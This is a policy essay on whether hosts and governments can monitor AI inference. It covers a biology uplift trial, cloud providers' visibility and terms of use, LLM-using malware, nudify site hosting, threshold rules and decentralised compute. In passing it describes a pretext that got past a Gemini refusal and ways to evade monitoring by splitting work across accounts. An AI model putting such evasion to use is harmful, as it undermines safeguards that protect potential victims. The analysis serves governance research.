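Advice on biological weapons differs from mass text because a few correct answers might matter more than millions of mediocre ones. The most direct public evidence on how much such advice helps comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One had the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The other had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory on five tasks that together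 resemble making a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group without it. With so few successes, a difference of one person is not meaningful. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered the success rate somewhat or more than doubled it.

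The researchers had planned for much higher completion rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It is therefore decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what novices could do in eight weeks, but it could easily have missed a smaller effect.

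Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology makes a stronger claim in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a press release on AISI's tests. It says that AI systems help non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously out of their reach. The underlying report, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, found that models beat its baseline of PhD-level experts by up to 60% on open-ended questions. But most of Hong and colleagues' participants failed even with models of roughly that generation, so a model that answers questions well clearly can't always get a beginner through an experiment.

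How much of this applies to current models depends on why the participants failed. On the task that required the most planning, the models often recommended the wrong materials, and better models should make such mistakes less often. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because videos show manual technique. A more knowledgeable model may not help much with manual skill, although one that watches through a camera and corrects the user might. The trial also provides no evidence about trained biologists, who know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

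The trial may be a better guide to models run locally than to today's best closed models. Judging by test scores, models that run on gaming cards are roughly a year behind the best models, so by late 2026 a novice could probably run something comparable to the trial's models at home.

### When a few answers are enough

Control over large computing clusters can still hold back someone who wants to attack a thousand networks within a week. It already fails to stop people from generating text in bulk. The biology trial exposes a more serious weakness, because its heaviest user went through only 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, about six hours' work for one gaming card. People who used the models more were also no better at growing cells. A cloud company looking for unusual volume would not notice such a user, and it would have no record of the use at all if the model ran at home.

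Harmful uses that need only one machine may be rare, but a single success could kill many people. A host could therefore stop nearly all automated misuse without preventing most of the expected damage.

The usual reply is that text alone is not enough to make a biological weapon. The person also needs a laboratory, equipment and biological material, some of which has to come from suppliers. A company that makes DNA to order can check the sequence and the customer, wherever the customer got the advice. Hong and colleagues' trial is consistent with the physical work being an obstacle, but it did not test buying materials, because the organisers supplied everything, including the laboratory. The reply also assumes that suppliers everywhere screen orders and that a skilled person can't make the restricted material from unrestricted parts. Where those assumptions hold, DNA suppliers are a much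 better chokepoint for this harm than anyone who rents out processors.

There is no such second chance with software flaws, because someone who finds one and writes an attack does not need to order anything. The only physical object left is the victim's computer, which is why the National Cyber Security Centre now tells organisations to install fixes within hours and to take systems off the internet if they cannot fix them.

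## How do companies that rent computing power enforce their terms of use?

A company that rents out processors can close the account of a customer who breaks its terms of use. How well it can enforce those terms depends on how much of a customer's work it can see. A company that runs models for its customers can read every question they send, whereas one that rents out bare machines may know little more than the name on the bill.

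### Four kinds of supplier

| What the company sells | What it can normally see | What it normally can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from its own list of models | Prompts, outputs, account, payment | What the customer does with the answers |
| Serverless inference, which runs a model the customer uploads | The weights, the traffic in and out, account, payment | The purpose of an unfamiliar model |
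| GPU rental by the hour | Account, payment, power use, amount and destination of network traffic | The model, the prompts and the outputs |
| A marketplace for other people's GPUs | Account, payment, hours rented | Most of what happens on the machine |

A company that offers its own list of models can see most clearly how customers use them. It can run a classifier, a program that estimates how likely a text is to be harmful, on both the question and the answer. Ansari points out that controls on the platform around a model can survive fine-tuning that removes the model's own safeguards. A classifier can therefore still work when the model no longer refuses anything.

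A provider cannot tell from a prompt who wrote it or why. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a China-linked attacker who asked Google's Gemini to find weaknesses in a system the attacker had already broken into. Gemini refused, but it helped after the attacker claimed to be taking part in a hacking contest. Google notes that the same prompts would have been harmless coming from a real contestant.

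With serverless inference, the host stores the model's weights and can check whether they match a known file, such as a model notorious for making fake nudes. A little more training changes the weights so that they no longer match, but the host can still scan the model's inputs and outputs. Amazon reserves the right to do this when customers run their own versions of its Nova models, according to AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*. The scanning is automatic, and Amazon says it doesn't keep the inputs or outputs.

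A GPU rental company rents out a machine, or part of one, and the customer installs whatever they like. The company could in principle inspect the disk, and the memory too unless the chip encrypts it, but customers pay on the understanding that it won't. The company is left with billing records and rough signs such as power use and network traffic. A group of GPUs that runs at full power for a month, exchanging a lot of data internally and little with the outside, is probably training a model. Small, steady exchanges with thousands of outside addresses suggest a public service, but the traffic of a translation app would look much the same as that of a nudify service.

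On marketplaces such as Vast.ai, the machine belongs to a third party rather than to the customer or the company that takes the payment. In *Vast.ai*, a review for SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Nishball and Patel complain that customers generally learn only where a machine is, not who runs it. The owner physically controls the machine but relies on the marketplace to know who the customer is. TensorDock's *Acceptable Use Policy* binds owners and renters to the same rules.

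Some companies sell more than one of these services. According to the investment research firm Sacra, RunPod rents out GPUs in data centres and spare capacity from outside hosts it has vetted, and also offers serverless inference. The product a customer picks therefore affects what RunPod can see of that customer.

### What the terms forbid and how companies check

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells access to AI models through a service called Bedrock. Its monitoring rules, described in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, vary by model. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may review anything a classifier flags. For OpenAI's closed models, it keeps only the flagged traffic, also for up to 30 days. AWS lists no such retention for open-weight models, and it explicitly exempts the ones OpenAI makes.

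So AWS keeps the fewest records on the use of the models whose safeguards are easiest to remove. This makes some sense if the purpose is to monitor the most capable models, and a customer who wants to use an open-weight model unobserved can run it elsewhere anyway. But AWS would have less evidence if it wanted to reconstruct a case of abuse involving an open-weight model.

These rules are recent. AWS promised in an earlier version of the page that no human would review prompts or outputs and that Bedrock did not store them. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, reports that AWS's service terms of 1 June 2026 allowed it to store them for up to 30 days.

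When AWS suspects a violation, it may email the customer for an explanation, and it may suspend a customer who breaks the rules or doesn't reply. It can also block images that appear to show child sexual abuse and report them to the authorities. The page gives no figures on how many requests the classifiers flag or how many customers AWS has suspended.

RunPod's written terms ban more. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories in Service* (2026) quotes a clause against illegal drugs, alcohol, games of chance and pornography. Read literally, that clause could prevent a wine shop from running a chatbot on RunPod. RunPod also forbids customers to upload viruses, but the clause ConductAtlas quotes concerns material that interferes with RunPod's own site and service. A different rule would be needed to prohibit using a rented GPU to write malware for use elsewhere.

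RunPod bars customers whose accounts it has closed from opening new ones, even under a borrowed name, according to a clause quoted by ConductAtlas. To enforce this, RunPod has to recognise the person. Its *Data Processing Agreement* lists names, addresses, emails and user IDs among the personal data it may handle, and RunPod promises not to process customers' personal data for its own purposes. These details don't prove who someone is unless the company checks them against a document. ConductAtlas adds that customers must declare that they are not under American sanctions, which also relies on their word.

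ConductAtlas found that 238 of the 343 platforms it tracks ban certain content in their terms, and 270 ban re-registration. These clauses give a company grounds to close an account, but no way to detect violations.

Other GPU companies differ in how much responsibility they accept. Fluidstack's *Acceptable Use* prohibits unlawful use, fraud and money laundering. In NVIDIA's cloud agreement, customers acknowledge that the company "does not manage or control" the content they upload. Under GPUhub's stricter *Custom Instance Agreement*, the company will suspend an account immediately if it discovers illegal content, and may report the customer to the police and hand over data.

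Amazon does publish figures on one kind of content, child sexual abuse material. According to Amazon, hotlines sent it 676 notices about 208 accounts across all its services in 2025. It acted in 1.22 days on average and found 595 of the notices correct. When a notice concerned an AWS customer, the customer resolved the problem without further intervention 91% of the time. Relying on the customer suits a photo-sharing site whose owners don't want the image either, but it would be of little use when the customer's business is making such images. Amazon gives no separate figures for Bedrock or rented GPUs, and comparable figures from smaller GPU companies are hard to find.

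### PROMPTSTEAL

In June 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group identified malware that queried a language model while stealing files. Google named it PROMPTSTEAL and attributed it to APT28, a Russian state hacking group that was using it against Ukraine. It was the first time Google had seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

The program was disguised as an image generator. While the victim used it, it sent prompts to Hugging Face, which runs many models for customers as well as storing them. The prompts requested one-line Windows commands from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight programming model, to collect information about the computer and copy the victim's documents into a folder. The program ran the model's replies without checking them and sent the results to the attackers' server.

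A single request would hardly have stood out, because system administrators need commands like these all the time and coding models are built to write them. The volume would not have stood out either, since a few short requests per victim are far fewer than a working programmer sends in a day.

The pattern across requests was more revealing, because PROMPTSTEAL carried its prompts ready-made and many infected computers would have sent identical wording from different networks. A host could have caught this by comparing requests across accounts, if it kept the prompts, or at least digital fingerprints of them, for long enough. Google also thinks the attackers used stolen access keys, which work like passwords that programs use to identify an account. A key that had always connected from one office might suddenly have appeared on several unrelated networks.

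Once alerted, Hugging Face could have cancelled the keys, and every copy of the malware that depended on them would have lost access to the model. Google mentions no action by Hugging Face.

If the attackers had run the model themselves, there would have been no keys to cancel. Even at 4 bits per weight, the model takes up 16 GB, which would be awkward to smuggle onto an office computer, and a computer with memory that delivers 50 GB per second would generate only about three tokens a second. APT28 would more likely have put the model on its own server, and Hugging Face would have seen at most one download. The victim's network staff might have had a slightly better chance of noticing the attack, because a connection to an unknown server looks odder than one to a popular AI site.

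APT28 did not strictly need a model at the moment of attack, either. Malware has traditionally carried its own commands, and the two tasks in PROMPTSTEAL's prompts were simple. A ban by the host would probably have done little more than inconvenience the group. In the formula for reduction in harm, displacement would have been close to 100%.

Google had more power over PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that prompted Gemini to rewrite the program's code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. Google disabled the assets behind the program and used what it learned to strengthen its classifiers and Gemini. It could do this because it controls access to Gemini, whereas a company that hosts open-weight models can improve only its own filters. In *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, Joyce (2025), the head of Google's threat intelligence group, concedes that there are "no direct mitigations" to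 prevent attackers from developing their own AI tools.

### The companies behind nudify sites

Nudify services are much easier to find than PROMPTSTEAL, because they advertise. Lakatos inspected the source code of 85 such sites for *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, a study that the publication Indicator released in 2025. Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of the sites, and Google's sign-in button appeared on 53.

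A content delivery company keeps copies of a site's pages close to its visitors and often shields the site from attacks. It doesn't necessarily run the image model, which may be on a rented GPU that an outside investigator usually can't trace. The study therefore identifies the companies that deliver these businesses' websites, but provides much less information about who supplies the computing power.

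The companies did not drop all of these customers after being named. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) checked ten of the top nudify sites late that year. Five used Cloudflare and six let visitors sign in with Google. Together, the ten sites received over 10 million visits in October, 4% more than six months before. Amazon, Cloudflare and Google may have removed other sites in the meantime, but any action they took was not enough to reduce total traffic to these ten.

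A larger survey the next year found a similar dependence. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, counted 181 sites in March 2026, including face-swap tools and general image editors that lacked safeguards. Of these sites, 104 used Cloudflare and 28 used Vercel, a web hosting company. Vercel's *Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits use for any unlawful purpose and gives an address for reporting abuse.

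ISD writes that nothing suggests these companies know that nudify services use them. This may be true of individual customers, since Cloudflare serves an enormous number of sites and does not review each one. But Indicator had publicly named Cloudflare the year before. Anyone can recognise a nudify site from its home page, so a provider could find such customers without reading private prompts.

ISD notes that the sites use common web software that lets operators move quickly to another provider after one removes them. It did not measure how many would move. If Cloudflare dropped all 104 of the sites it serves, or 57% of the sample, and nine in ten found a new provider, the number of sites would fall by about 6%.

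ISD looked closely at 28 of the busier sites and found at least a dozen clusters of sites that each appeared to share an operator. One operator ran a second site with a similar name, and ISD suspects that operators keep extra sites partly in case one is taken down. But running several sites can also make them easier for a diligent host to find. Ten of the sites shared a single address at Vercel, so investigating one could have led to the other nine.

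### The case against closer scanning

Customers send hosts medical notes, unreleased financial accounts and source code. If a host stores prompts for a month, a thief could steal them or a court could demand them. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries intrudes on privacy far more directly than monitoring training runs, and that the law on it is less developed than the technology.

Large customers evidently care about privacy. AWS exempts companies in a special programme from its 30-day storage of Claude Fable traffic until the end of 2026. After that, it plans to let them use their own storage and encryption keys. This compromise is sensible if AWS knows the exempt companies well and they pose little risk, but small firms and lone researchers who don't qualify get less privacy.

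False alarms are a more technical problem. If a fraction b of requests is abusive, and a classifier flags a fraction s of the abusive requests and a fraction f of the innocent ones, then

share of flags that are correct = b × s ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f).

Suppose one in 10,000 requests to a host is abusive, and the host uses a classifier that catches 90% of abuse and wrongly flags 1% of innocent requests. Out of a million requests, it would flag 90 abusive ones and 9,999 innocent ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one innocent request in 11,000.

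Amazon had a similar error rate in 2025 when it scanned training data, rather than customers' activity, for child sexual abuse material. It scanned billions of items from the public web before training its models on them, and reported 1,098,047 possible images and videos of abuse to the American clearing house for such reports. After human review, Amazon found that 99.60% were false alarms and withdrew them, which left 4,376. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* recounts that Amazon could not provide details of where the material came from, so the reports were of little use to investigators even before the correction.

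A loose filter is reasonable when it only removes pictures from a training set, but much less so when it can lead to a report to the authorities or a closed account. Amazon says it has since improved its detection. Its photo storage service uses a more precise method, matching uploads against known abuse images and having people verify the matches, and reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts that year. But matching requires a known original, so it cannot recognise a picture that a model has just made.

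If a host cuts off a business by mistake, the business may have little recourse. According to a machine-written summary in ConductAtlas' *RunPod Terms of Service*, RunPod caps what it owes a customer at $100 or the last six months' payments, whichever is less. The customer therefore bears most of the loss from an error, which gives the host less reason to be careful.

Strict hosts also risk losing business to lax ones. A company that forbids all pornography turns away people who make lawful adult images along with those who make fakes of their classmates, and both can look for a host with looser rules. Little evidence shows how many customers leave for this reason, and a host may be willing to lose some of them. But the fear of losing customers discourages any one company from acting first, and ISD concludes that sustained enforcement against nudify sites would probably require several providers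 to act together.

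## Could governments monitor large-scale inference?

If a law bound every hosting company at once, none would have to fear losing customers by acting first. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) proposes such legal duties for companies that supply computing power. It compares these duties with those of airlines, which must verify passengers' identities, keep records and refuse boarding in specified cases, and those of banks, which must do much the same to prevent money laundering.

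### Four jobs for a cloud company

Under the proposal, a cloud company would protect its customers' models and data from theft. It would record how much computing each customer uses, so that investigators could trace an incident to a real person or company. It would verify each customer's identity and some facts about the work, such as whether a deployed system has any licence the law requires. It would enforce the rules by restricting customers who break them or shutting down a dangerous system, such as one that spreads between machines like a computer worm.

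Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the paper, had already argued for the identity checks. According to Ansari's summary, they argued that the American government should require know-your-customer checks for advanced AI development, modelled on anti-money-laundering rules.

Heim and colleagues want the duties to cover only the largest customers, whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer's internal use of its own data centres would count too. Their definition of a compute provider excludes services that sell access to ready-made models, although Heim and colleagues think the same four jobs could help there too. This is a large omission for monitoring inference, because many people use models only through such services.

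### From a few long jobs to many short requests

A large training run has one customer, whose identity the host can check once, before the run starts. Inference is a series of small requests, many generated by other programs, and the host's customer is often a business with its own users. In that case, the host can verify who runs the service but not who typed the question.

A regulator who learns of a training run in its first week can still stop it before anyone uses the model. But a model answers a request within seconds, so only an automatic control can block that request in time.

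Inference is also easier to divide than training. Processors that train a model together have to exchange results constantly, so it helps to keep them in one place. Ansari notes that newer training methods need less communication, but separate inference requests need none, so a customer can easily send half of them to a different company.

### The law in late 2026

Ansari examined three sets of rules based on training compute and found that none imposes any obligation on inference. Of the three, the EU's AI Act is in force, the British code is not binding, and President Trump has revoked US Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations.

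That order also called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require American cloud companies to verify these customers' identities and report any who trained a highly capable model. With the order revoked, the proposal's status in late 2026 is unclear. The proposal's reporting requirement covered only training, not inference.

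For nearly twenty years, cloud companies have relied on the understanding that renting out computing power is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would let the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, regulate remote use of controlled chips as well as their shipment. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The Senate had still not passed it in mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

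BIS then went ahead without it. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they appeared to be free to rent them in countries such as Malaysia, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. BIS (2026) announced an interim rule to close this gap. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, with public comments open until 19 January 2027.

The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. The restricted companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China,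 Russia or Iran. A data centre that already gives them access above the threshold has 90 days to get a licence.

The rule covers inference, though it does not single it out. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the rule applies when someone uses rented chips to train models for restricted companies or to supply models to them. The one notable exception is for systems that only rank or suggest products and content, as online shops do, and not for any that generate new content. American law now treats these two kinds of inference differently, but only for restricted companies, so the rule would not affect an American fraud ring that rented ten thousand chips in Ohio.

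It does create a strict know-your-customer check. A supplier has to ask a foreign data centre whether its customers are restricted companies. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the law presumes the supplier knows of a violation. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that BIS expects suppliers to keep records of the data centre's own checks, including who owns its customers directly or indirectly. A data centre that doesn't know its customers therefore risks losing its supply of chips, which is a much stronger incentive than anything in the hosting companies' voluntary terms.

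The rule may not survive in this form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) casts doubt on whether BIS has the authority for all of it, since the bureau used to advise that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity and had pressed Congress to pass the Act. BIS now maintains that such rentals to Chinese companies have been illegal since 2023. The rule also removed an earlier control on exporting model weights that was never enforced, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

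### What the technology can show

Heim and colleagues argue that hosts can work out two things from information they mostly already have: what type of work a customer is running, such as training or inference, and how much computing it takes. The second is simple arithmetic:

operations ≈ chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds

A hundred chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second would perform about 10^23 operations in a month at 40% utilization. A language model needs roughly two operations per active parameter to process a token, so a 32-billion-parameter model could process about 1.6 trillion tokens in that month. The amount of computation would be the same whether the tokens were customer-service replies or phishing messages.

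To learn more than that, a host needs other methods. Ansari lists twenty ways to govern inference and rates each on a four-point scale: six are for monitoring, seven for verification and seven for enforcement. "Currently deployable" means a major provider has the underlying technology in production, "near-term" means roughly two to three years away, "requires R&D" means five to ten, and "speculative" means the method exists only as an academic concept. Fifteen of the twenty are rated currently deployable. The table shows eight examples, with a weak point of each.

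| Method | Ansari's rating | What it can show or do | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting tokens | Currently deployable | Show how much an account uses | Users with several accounts |
| Account identity and request logs | Currently deployable | Link a request to an account | Stolen or false identities |
| Rate limits | Currently deployable | Cap each account's use | Users with several accounts |
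| Logging which experts a model activates | Near-term | Show the broad kind of task | Works only for mixture-of-experts models |
| Attested hardware | Near-term | Prove which software ran | Says nothing about purpose |
| A certificate for each output | Requires R&D | Tie an output to a model and its input | No working product |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Requires R&D | Do the same without revealing either | Far too slow for large models |
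| Power use per request | Speculative | Show how much energy a request took | No provider offers it |

Data centres already measure their electricity use, but none of the companies Ansari studied reports it for each request. The overall power and traffic patterns described earlier can help distinguish training from inference, but not lawful inference from abuse.

Providers built their existing account controls mostly to manage billing and capacity. Anthropic's lowest tier allows 50 requests a minute and its highest allows 4,000. OpenAI customers qualify for the top tier after paying $1,000. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and Google keeps them for 90, but OpenAI lets approved customers opt out of content storage. Ansari calls these measures authenticated identity because an account with a password and a credit card falls short of a full know-your-customer check.

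### Confidential computing

Confidential computing stops a host from reading the memory of a machine it rents out. The customer's program runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware. The chip encrypts the program's memory with a key that never leaves the chip. When the program starts, the chip calculates a digital fingerprint of the software and signs it with another key, which the manufacturer built in. The customer checks the signature and the fingerprint before sending any data, a step called attestation. Only the protected program can then read what the customer sends.

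A hospital could use this to process patients' notes on a rented machine without trusting the host's staff. A thief or a court could get only encrypted data from the host. But the host would also see only encrypted data if it wanted to scan the prompts for fraud. It could still estimate how much inference the customer runs from billing and traffic records, but it couldn't read the content, which most tests for misuse depend on.

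Attestation could restore some of this visibility. A regulator might require the protected software to include an approved classifier that checks prompts inside the chip and reports only serious matches. Heim and colleagues suggest that customers could also use attestation to prove facts about their work, such as what kind of data they trained on, without revealing the data. Both ideas need further development.

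Proving which model is running is easier but of limited use. Any fine-tuning changes a model's fingerprint, so a host that accepted only approved fingerprints would have to reject every privately modified model until someone had examined it.

Google rents out machines for confidential computing, and Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips support it. None of the four providers Ansari studied offers confidential computing through its standard API. Ansari attributes this to the companies' product decisions, since the technology exists.

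### Who can get around the fifteen?

The figure of fifteen is based only on the documentation of four companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) as of May 2026. Ansari did not rate the smaller GPU rental companies, where customers install their own software, and treats local execution as a limit on coverage. A rating of "currently deployable" means only that companies sell the technology, not that a regulator could rely on it.

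One person also made all the ratings. A second rater checked seven of the twenty, chosen at random. The second rater agreed on five and was one step more pessimistic on the other two. The weighted kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.74. The unweighted kappa, which treats small and large disagreements alike, was 0.53. Ansari warns against reading much into a sample of seven.

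Ansari also judged each method against twelve kinds of adversary, combining three levels of resources with four roles: developer, deployer, user and fine-tuner. Thirteen of the twenty methods are adequate against a user with few resources, six against one with moderate resources, and three against a state-level user. None is adequate against a state that runs the model itself, and seventeen fail outright because the state controls the servers that are supposed to supply the evidence.

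The other three (attested hardware, cryptographic signatures on an agent's use of tools, and rate limits) get a rating of "partial". That seems generous for rate limits. Ansari reasons that even a state with its own servers must use a commercial platform to reach commercial scale, but a state may not need one to run a few thousand agents against a foreign network.

### Where would a threshold go?

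A size threshold would spare small users from reporting. The American rule already has one, at about 750 chips, but that many chips can run a lot of inference. With batching, the 32-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples could write about 3,100 tokens a second on each chip, or 200 billion a day on 750 chips. At that rate, an attacker could make the 700 attempts at AISI's cyber range discussed earlier, at 100 million tokens each, in about eight hours with 750 chips or in a month with nine.

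A threshold for national AI industries is about eighty times too high to catch this attacker. If regulators lowered it to nine chips, they would also catch start-ups and university departments. Counting each customer's monthly tokens instead of its chips would not solve the problem, because a company with 10,000 employees who each used 320,000 tokens per working day would also reach 70 billion a month. Programmers who work with agents could easily use 320,000 tokens a day.

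Users can also split their work. If the threshold is T tokens a month and someone wants W, then

accounts needed ≈ W ÷ T.

If the threshold were a billion tokens per account, an evader could stay under it by splitting 70 billion tokens across about 70 accounts. Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in its complaint about distillation, so 70 would not be hard to get where false identities are cheap. Know-your-customer checks would help by making each false identity more expensive. If the threshold were ten times lower, an evader would need ten times as many identities, but the host would also have to check many more lawful customers.

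The American rule is meant to prevent splitting. It takes into account who owns the customer, covers access through intermediaries, and adds up capacity across "linked data centers" that share work as one. Counting linked sites together suits training, which benefits from fast connections between sites. But someone who wants only inference can use several unconnected sites, which the rule appears to count separately.

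Any fixed threshold would also go out of date. Ansari estimates that the training computation needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year. If the same held for inference, a threshold would allow 27 times as much work of the same quality after three years. The price of inference is probably falling faster. Gomes cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price at a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task.

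### Surveillance and jurisdiction

Heim and colleagues try to protect privacy by limiting the scheme to large customers and to high-level facts about their computing. They acknowledge that this balance gets harder to strike as cloud companies play a bigger role. Some governments already make telephone and internet companies keep records of their customers' activities for a set time. Similar records of AI use could reveal a lot about a journalist or a political party, even if they left out the prompts.

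A government that wants to find misuse would soon want the prompts as well. Ansari writes that monitoring queries is legally closer to intercepting communications than to financial reporting, and that it is unresolved whether laws such as the EU's data protection regulation would permit monitoring detailed enough to be useful. The version of the scheme easiest to defend on privacy grounds would show a government which companies run a lot of inference, but little about what they use it for.

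Most governments have no domestic cloud company to give orders to. A user in one country may send a question to a company based in a second, which answers it in a third on chips designed in a fourth. Lehdonvirta and colleagues (2024), cited by Gomes, found public cloud regions with GPUs in only 30 countries. The United States and China together had 49 of these regions, and the rest of the world had 52. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme depends on many countries adopting it, because customers could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight. A country with no GPUs of its own can still restrict what foreign providers sell to its residents, but it would depend on those providers or their governments for the records.

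## Can decentralised networks replace data centres and hosting companies?

A customer refused by every hosting company could in principle use computers that no hosting company owns. The phrase "decentralised AI" covers three ways of doing this. Some networks split one model across many computers, so that owners of small machines can run a large model together. Marketplaces match buyers with independent GPU owners, and each job normally runs entirely on one owner's machines. Other networks train new models by exchanging updates over the internet.

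### One model on many computers

A language model processes text in layers, each of which works on the previous layer's output. Petals, a free program first released in 2022, uses this structure to spread a model over volunteers' computers, each of which holds a few consecutive layers. The user's computer converts the question into numbers and sends them to a machine with the first layers, which runs those layers and returns an intermediate result. The user's computer sends this result to a machine with the next layers, and so on through the last layer. The final result determines one token of the answer, and the process repeats for the next token.

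The intermediate results are small. A model that represents each token by 5,120 numbers sends about 10 KB per token between machines at 16 bits, which any home connection can handle. Delay is the bigger problem:

time per token ≈ number of machines × (network delay + computing time on each)

Suppose sixteen people each contribute one of the sixteen gaming cards that Mistral Large 4 needs. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) recorded a median round-trip delay of 28 milliseconds among contributors to a training run. With that delay for each card, the network alone would add 448 milliseconds to every token, so the user would get at most about two tokens a second, however fast the cards were. An agent would need two and a half hours to write 20,000 tokens.

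Some of this delay is avoidable. Machines can pass results directly to each other instead of through the user's computer, and the user's question needs only one trip because the model processes all its tokens together. A network can also keep its machines busy by serving many users at once, though each user still waits, so this suits bulk work that doesn't need quick replies. The start-up Prime Intellect split models this way to generate training data in its SYNTHETIC-2 project, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Spammers could also tolerate the delay, but they can usually manage with a small model on one card. People who run long agent tasks have the most to gain from a large shared model, but the delay also affects them more than anyone else.

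### Marketplaces for independent machines

A marketplace avoids the delay because the customer rents a whole machine or cluster. A company runs an ordinary marketplace such as Vast.ai, and decentralised marketplaces try to replace that company with a blockchain, a transaction record that many computers maintain jointly. *Prime Intellect's Case for Decentralized AI* explains that a blockchain lets participants join and leave without presenting credentials, lets anyone check how the network distributes rewards, and provides a way to settle payments. It describes Prime Intellect's own protocol as a test version.

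A marketplace is the most practical of the three arrangements for someone whom hosts have refused, since a rented server works just as well whoever owns it. But most machines that can hold the largest models are in data centres, so a marketplace does more to remove a check on the customer's identity than to remove the need for a data centre. The machine's owner, and any data centre that houses it, can still disconnect it.

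Prime Intellect has meanwhile become a hosting company itself. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) describes how more than 2,000 of the company's agents rewrote a program in two weeks. The agents used over 200 billion tokens from GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Prime Intellect hosts on its own inference service. That is nearly three times as many tokens as the 700 attempts at AISI's cyber range would take.

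### Training with rare exchanges

When many machines train one model in the usual way, each works on different examples, and they combine their corrections before the next step. Home connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI calculates that training a 671-billion-parameter model this way would take about 5,000 years if every participant uploaded at 60 megabits per second.

DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, makes the exchanges rare. All participants start a round with the same weights. Each then trains alone for many steps, calculates how far its weights have moved, and shares only that change. The participants average the changes and apply the result, which gives everyone the same weights again:

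new weights = old weights + α × average of (each participant's weights − old weights)

Here α sets how much of the average change to apply. DiLoCo's developers found that participants could train alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality, which cuts the traffic 500-fold. The loss grows with the number of participants, because their copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. According to Epoch AI, going from one participant to eight is like losing a third of the computing power. A simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 participants would need six times as much computation as a data centre.

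Participants can also compress what they send. In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), they divided the changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each. Each number sent took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block shrank from 131,072 bits to 896, or 146-fold. Participants saved what they left out and added it to the next round. They also exchanged updates only every 30 steps, so traffic fell to about 1/4,400 of what full exchanges after every step would require.

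### Where the work was done

DiLoCo reduces network traffic but not memory use, since each participant still has to hold the whole model. This has kept most home computers out of the larger runs. The table lists four runs that trained a model from scratch. MMLU is a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Run | Model and training data | Participants | Hardware | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
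| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | Up to 14 approved machines | Up to 112 H100s | 32.7% |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | 40 billion parameters, 1.2 trillion tokens | Approved participants only | Machines able to hold a 40-billion-parameter model | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B (Templar) | 72 billion parameters, 1.1 trillion tokens | At least 70 in total, about 17 per round | At least 8 B200s each | 67.1% |
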